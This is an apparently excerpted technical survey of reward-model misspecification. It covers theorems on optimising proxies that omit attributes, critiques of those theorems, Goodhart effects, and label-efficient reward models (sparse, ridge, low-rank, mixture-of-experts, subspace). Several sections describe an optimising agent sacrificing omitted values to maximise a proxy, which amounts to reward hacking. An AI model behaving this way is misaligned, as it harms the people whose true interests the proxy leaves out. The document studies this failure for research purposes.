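*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) contains the best-known theoretical result on omitted features. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only $J<L$ of them. True utility $U$ increases with every attribute, and the proxy increases with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a state $s$ is feasible if $C(s)\le0$, where the cost function $C$ also increases with every attribute. The robot gradually changes the state until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value.

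The first theorem shows that if this process converges to a state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome is bad for the person. For every utility level $u$, the states with $C(s)\le0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings true utility down to $u$ or below, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, the guarantee also fails for some incomplete proxy and some path of optimisation.

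Their example is a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts at $(2,2,6,6)$, with a utility of 16, and optimises only the first two attributes. It can first use the spare resources to reach $(3.7,3.7,6,6)$, which raises utility to 19.5. After that it has to take resources from diversity and well-being, and it ends at $(7.1,7.1,0,0)$ with a utility of 14.1. (The loss is limited here. A sum of squares stops increasing with an attribute once the attribute is negative, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.)

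A feature whose weight a sparse estimator wrongly sets to zero is an unmentioned attribute in this sense. However, the theorem doesn't cover the case where both reward and cost are linear in the features, because the compactness condition fails. If all features cost the same in that case, it is best to spend a fixed budget on the feature with the largest weight, which a sparse estimator has very likely kept. Omitting a feature does harm in the linear case when that feature offers more true reward for its cost than the features in the proxy.

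Features of real responses also have limited ranges. If no feature can change by more than 1, the omitted features can lower the policy's true reward by at most the sum of the absolute values of their weights. With 2,028 omitted weights of 0.001, that sum is 2.0, but these weights add only 0.002 to the empirical error. To lose the full 2.0, the policy would have to move every omitted feature by 1 in the wrong direction. Noise wouldn't do this, but a common cause could. For example, a length limit could force the policy to leave out many details that each add a little value to make room for one feature that the reward model measures.

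### How general is the result?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the lower bounds on the attributes may prevent any harm. Let true utility be $x+y$, let the proxy be $x$, and let the feasible states satisfy $2^x+2^y\le20$ with neither attribute below zero. Maximising the proxy leads to $x\approx4.25$ and $y=0$, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at $(3,3)$, with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at $(2,2)$, with a utility of 4.

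The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If we pass $x+y$ through a logistic curve, utility can't fall below zero and the condition fails. But the new function ranks states in the same order, so the proxy misleads the robot in the same way.

Neth also points out that leaving out attributes is only one way to simplify an objective. A proxy can include every attribute but weight them wrongly, or it can replace the attribute people care about with one that correlates with it. For example, the box-picking robot of Hwang and colleagues learned colour instead of size. The $\ell_1$ penalty can produce similar stand-ins, as in the earlier example of formality.

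In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that the results depend mostly on the assumptions, in particular that utility and cost increase with every attribute. Another criticised the proposed remedies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person gains if the robot holds unmentioned attributes constant, but the reviewer objected that a robot holding tree height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. They also show that the person can gain by repeatedly giving the robot a new proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most relative to their cost, as long as the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly. The reviewer objected that finding the most important attributes already requires knowing the true utility function.

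The second remedy can still guide the design of reward models, because developers can get some of the missing knowledge from labels. If a developer collects new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs, a feature the policy has begun to neglect will vary more in those pairs, so the next reward model is more likely to detect it.

Including every attribute doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that increase with all the attributes people care about but trade them off differently. When the feasible states are bounded, such a proxy can hold true utility at or below a level $\eta$ exactly when true utility is that low somewhere on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. In the paper's restaurant example, an agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction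 can still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Cross and colleagues also prove that a proxy can closely match true values almost everywhere and still be catastrophic, because it may have a narrow peak at the worst possible state. A smooth linear reward can't have an arbitrary peak, but omitting a rare feature has a similar effect. The reward model is right about nearly every response and badly wrong about a few, which optimisation can find. They stress that their theorems show only that such proxies exist, not how often training produces them.

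Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed reward needs to be safe. Let $p$ be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. Let $q$ be roughly the true reward that results from optimising an arbitrary objective, and $V$ the lowest acceptable reward. They show that the proxy must contain at least

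$$\frac1p\left(V\log_2\frac Vq+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right)$$

bits of information about the true reward. For $p=10^{-6}$, $V=0.5$ and $q=0.01$, this is 2.3 million bits, while 5,000 comparisons supply at most 5,000. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about another. A linear reward is the opposite case, since 2,048 weights determine the score of every response. The bound becomes relevant to the extent that the features miss what makes particular outcomes good or bad.

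Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation of a suitable proxy can do better than no optimisation, however few bits the proxy contains. This fits the experiments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), where optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowered the true reward in a wide range of environments. A developer who suspects that the reward model omits something important therefore has a reason to use a stronger KL penalty.

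### Pooling many people

Pooling labellers increases the number of relevant features. Suppose 50 people each care about 20 features, chosen at random from 2,048. The expected number of features that matter to at least one of them is

$$2{,}048\left(1-\left(1-\frac{20}{2{,}048}\right)^{50}\right)\approx790.$$

With $k=790$, the sparse rate is 0.15 at 5,000 comparisons, eight times the rate for a single person with $k=20$. The advantage over $d/n$ falls from a factor of 22 to less than 3.

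The sparse rate understates the problem with pooling people's labels here. Suppose each person's non-zero weights are 0.2. When preferences are weak, the pooled labels behave roughly as if they came from the average reward, and a feature that matters to one person in 50 has an average weight of 0.004. Detecting a weight that small would take around 4 million comparisons. Even a perfect estimate of the average reward would explain only about 3% of the variance in any one person's reward gaps, because averaging shrinks most of each person's weights to nearly zero.

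People's preferences surely overlap more than this. If everyone shares 15 features and each person has only 5 others, picked at random, about 250 features have non-zero weights in the average reward. But the 235 or so features that aren't shared by everyone contribute less than 1% of its variance, so an estimator that finds only the 15 shared features loses almost nothing. The average reward now explains about 76% of the variance in each person's reward. The remaining 24% reflects individual preferences, which no pooled reward model can recover, however many labels it is trained on.

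### Personalised reward models

Fitting a separate sparse model to each person would avoid the averaging, but it would need about 9,300 comparisons per person for a typical error of 0.1. To use fewer, the people have to share something. One possibility is that their tastes differ along only a few directions. Write person $i$'s reward weights as

$$\theta_i=\sum_{l=1}^{r}a_{il}\,v_l,$$

where the directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ are the same for everyone and the coefficients $a_{il}$ are personal. The matrix of everyone's weights then has rank $r$. None of the weights has to be zero, so this structure can hold when sparsity fails completely.

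A low-rank model of $m$ people has about $r(m+d)$ numbers to estimate instead of $md$. With $r=5$, this is 210 numbers per person for 50 people, but only 7 for 5,000 people. A separate sparse fit needs 93 per person, according to $k\ln(d/k)$. The low-rank total still grows with $d$, but because everyone shares the same directions, the number per person falls as more people are added. By this count, the low-rank model needs fewer numbers than separate sparse fits once there are more than about 120 people. Once the directions are known, a new person adds only five unknowns. In the example where people choose all their features at random, however, 50 people have close to 50 independent directions, and a low-rank model would miss most of their preferences.

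Mixture-of-experts reward models use a similar idea. They combine several smaller reward models, called experts, with a router that sets each expert's weight. If the experts were linear heads on the same features and each person had a fixed set of mixing weights, this would be the low-rank model above.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) compares two training objectives for such a model, using the same architecture and data. The new objective encourages sparsity and diversity among the experts. In a controlled test, it raised expert purity, which measures how cleanly the experts separate the underlying categories, from 60.8% to 84.8%. Adapting the router to new preferences with 50 examples then improved performance by 25.81 points, about 2.7 times the gain from the same procedure with conventionally trained experts.

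This is good evidence that separating the experts reduces the data needed for personalisation. It doesn't show that each person's reward depends on few features, since an expert can use any number of them. Fifty examples are enough only because the experts have already learned most of what is needed to model a new person's preferences. Someone whose preferences the experts don't cover would gain much less.

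*PrefMoE* (2026) applies a mixture of experts to conflicting labels in control tasks, where annotators compare sequences of states and actions. Its router combines the experts according to the content of the sequence, so the model can apply different criteria in different situations. But it still makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about the same pair. To represent their disagreement, it would need some information about who is judging.

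### Few directions instead of few features

A dense reward can also be easy to estimate for a single population if the features vary mostly along a few directions. Ridge regression takes advantage of this with a squared penalty. In the idealised case of weak preferences, add $\frac{\lambda}{8}\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, and let $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. The expected empirical error is then at most about

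$$\frac4n\,d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)+\frac\lambda4\,\|\theta^*\|_2^2,\qquad d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}.$$

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ if its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is much larger than the penalty $\lambda$, and nearly 0 if it is much smaller. For $\mu_j=j^{-2}$ and $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the first hundred directions have eigenvalues of at least $\lambda$, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is about 150 when summed over all 2,048 directions.

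If every direction has the same weight, 0.78, chosen so that the typical reward gap is 1, the estimation term is about 0.12 at 5,000 comparisons and the bias term is at most 0.03. The total is at most 0.15, compared with 1.6 for maximum likelihood, even though no weight is zero in these coordinates. Most of the 2,048 directions vary too little to affect the reward gaps much, so shrinking their weights adds little error.

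The bias can still be large for responses unlike the compared pairs. The thousandth direction has an eigenvalue of $10^{-6}$, and the penalty shrinks its weight by 99%. If a trained policy moves far in that direction, the reward model will miss nearly all of the effect. Ridge regression handles the rare safety feature better than the $\ell_1$ penalty does. If the feature is uncorrelated with the others and all five labels favour the safe response, a penalty of $\lambda=10^{-4}$ gives it a weight of about $-2.6$ instead of zero. This estimate has the right sign but is very imprecise because it is based on only five labels.

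*Navigating Sparsities in High-Dimensional Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Chen and Zheng, 2025) compares sparse weights with sparse eigenvalues. It studies an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with at least as many features as there are rounds. The lasso works when few weights are non-zero. When few eigenvalues are large, ridgeless least squares is suitable; it picks the shortest weight vector among those that fit the data best. Neither method can exploit both structures, and the problem is in general unsolvable without at least one of them.

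Their method, HOPE, can use either structure or both. It first selects features that seem relevant, then estimates each new option's expected reward instead of the whole weight vector. For this, it separates the part of the data that bears on the option from the rest, rewrites the rest in coordinates where it is approximately sparse, and applies the lasso. HOPE matches earlier guarantees when only one structure is present, and it has the first guarantees for cases where options have both structures or where some have one and some have the other.

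These results assume numerical rewards and Gaussian or similarly well-behaved features, so they don't apply directly to human choices. Ridgeless fitting is especially hard to apply to choices because, without a penalty, Bradley–Terry weights usually grow without limit when there are more features than comparisons. Adding the squared penalty used in ridge regression prevents this.

### Low-dimensional subspaces of network weights

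When developers train a whole network, they can limit how its weights change instead of limiting the number of features. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write the network's weights as $w=w_0+Az$, where $z$ has far fewer entries than $w$. They first train the full network on a small dataset to get $w_0$, and build $A$ from the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. They then use the remaining labels to update only $z$. Their method, PreferenceEKF, also tracks the uncertainty in $z$ and uses it to choose the comparisons that should be most informative.

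On simulated control tasks, PreferenceEKF used labels at least as efficiently as four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster. All of these methods estimate uncertainty in a neural network, so the comparison doesn't show whether a subspace needs fewer labels than a sparse linear head. It also doesn't show whether the approach works for language models.

A subspace also introduces omission bias, because the reward model can't learn anything that requires a change outside the subspace. Zhou and Biyik also consider random subspaces, which can work for large networks because many different settings of the weights give similar rewards. Random subspaces would work poorly for a linear head on well-covered features, where only one weight vector is correct. A random 100-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space contains, on average, only about 5% of a fixed vector's squared length.

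### Which structure suits which data?

The table compares the four structures, leaving out constants. The rank of 5 and the subspace of 100 dimensions are illustrative.

| Structure | What replaces $d$ | Value | Data that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights, $k=20$ | $k\ln(d/k)$ | 93 | Features fixed in advance, few of which affect choices |
| Fast-decaying eigenvalues | $d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)$ | 150 | Hidden states that vary mainly in a few directions |
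| Low rank across people | $r$ for each new person | 5 | Many identified labellers whose tastes differ in a few ways |
| Subspace of network weights | Length of $z$ | 100 | A fully trained network and some initial comparisons |

A developer can check the second structure before buying any labels, because the Gram matrix depends only on the compared responses. Checking sparsity requires labels, because sparsity is a property of the labellers' preferences. In the example with eigenvalues $j^{-2}$, the sparse rate is lower than the ridge rate only if fewer than about 38 features matter. If a developer expects more features to matter, or doubts that preferences are sparse in the chosen coordinates, ridge regression is the better default for hidden states of this kind.
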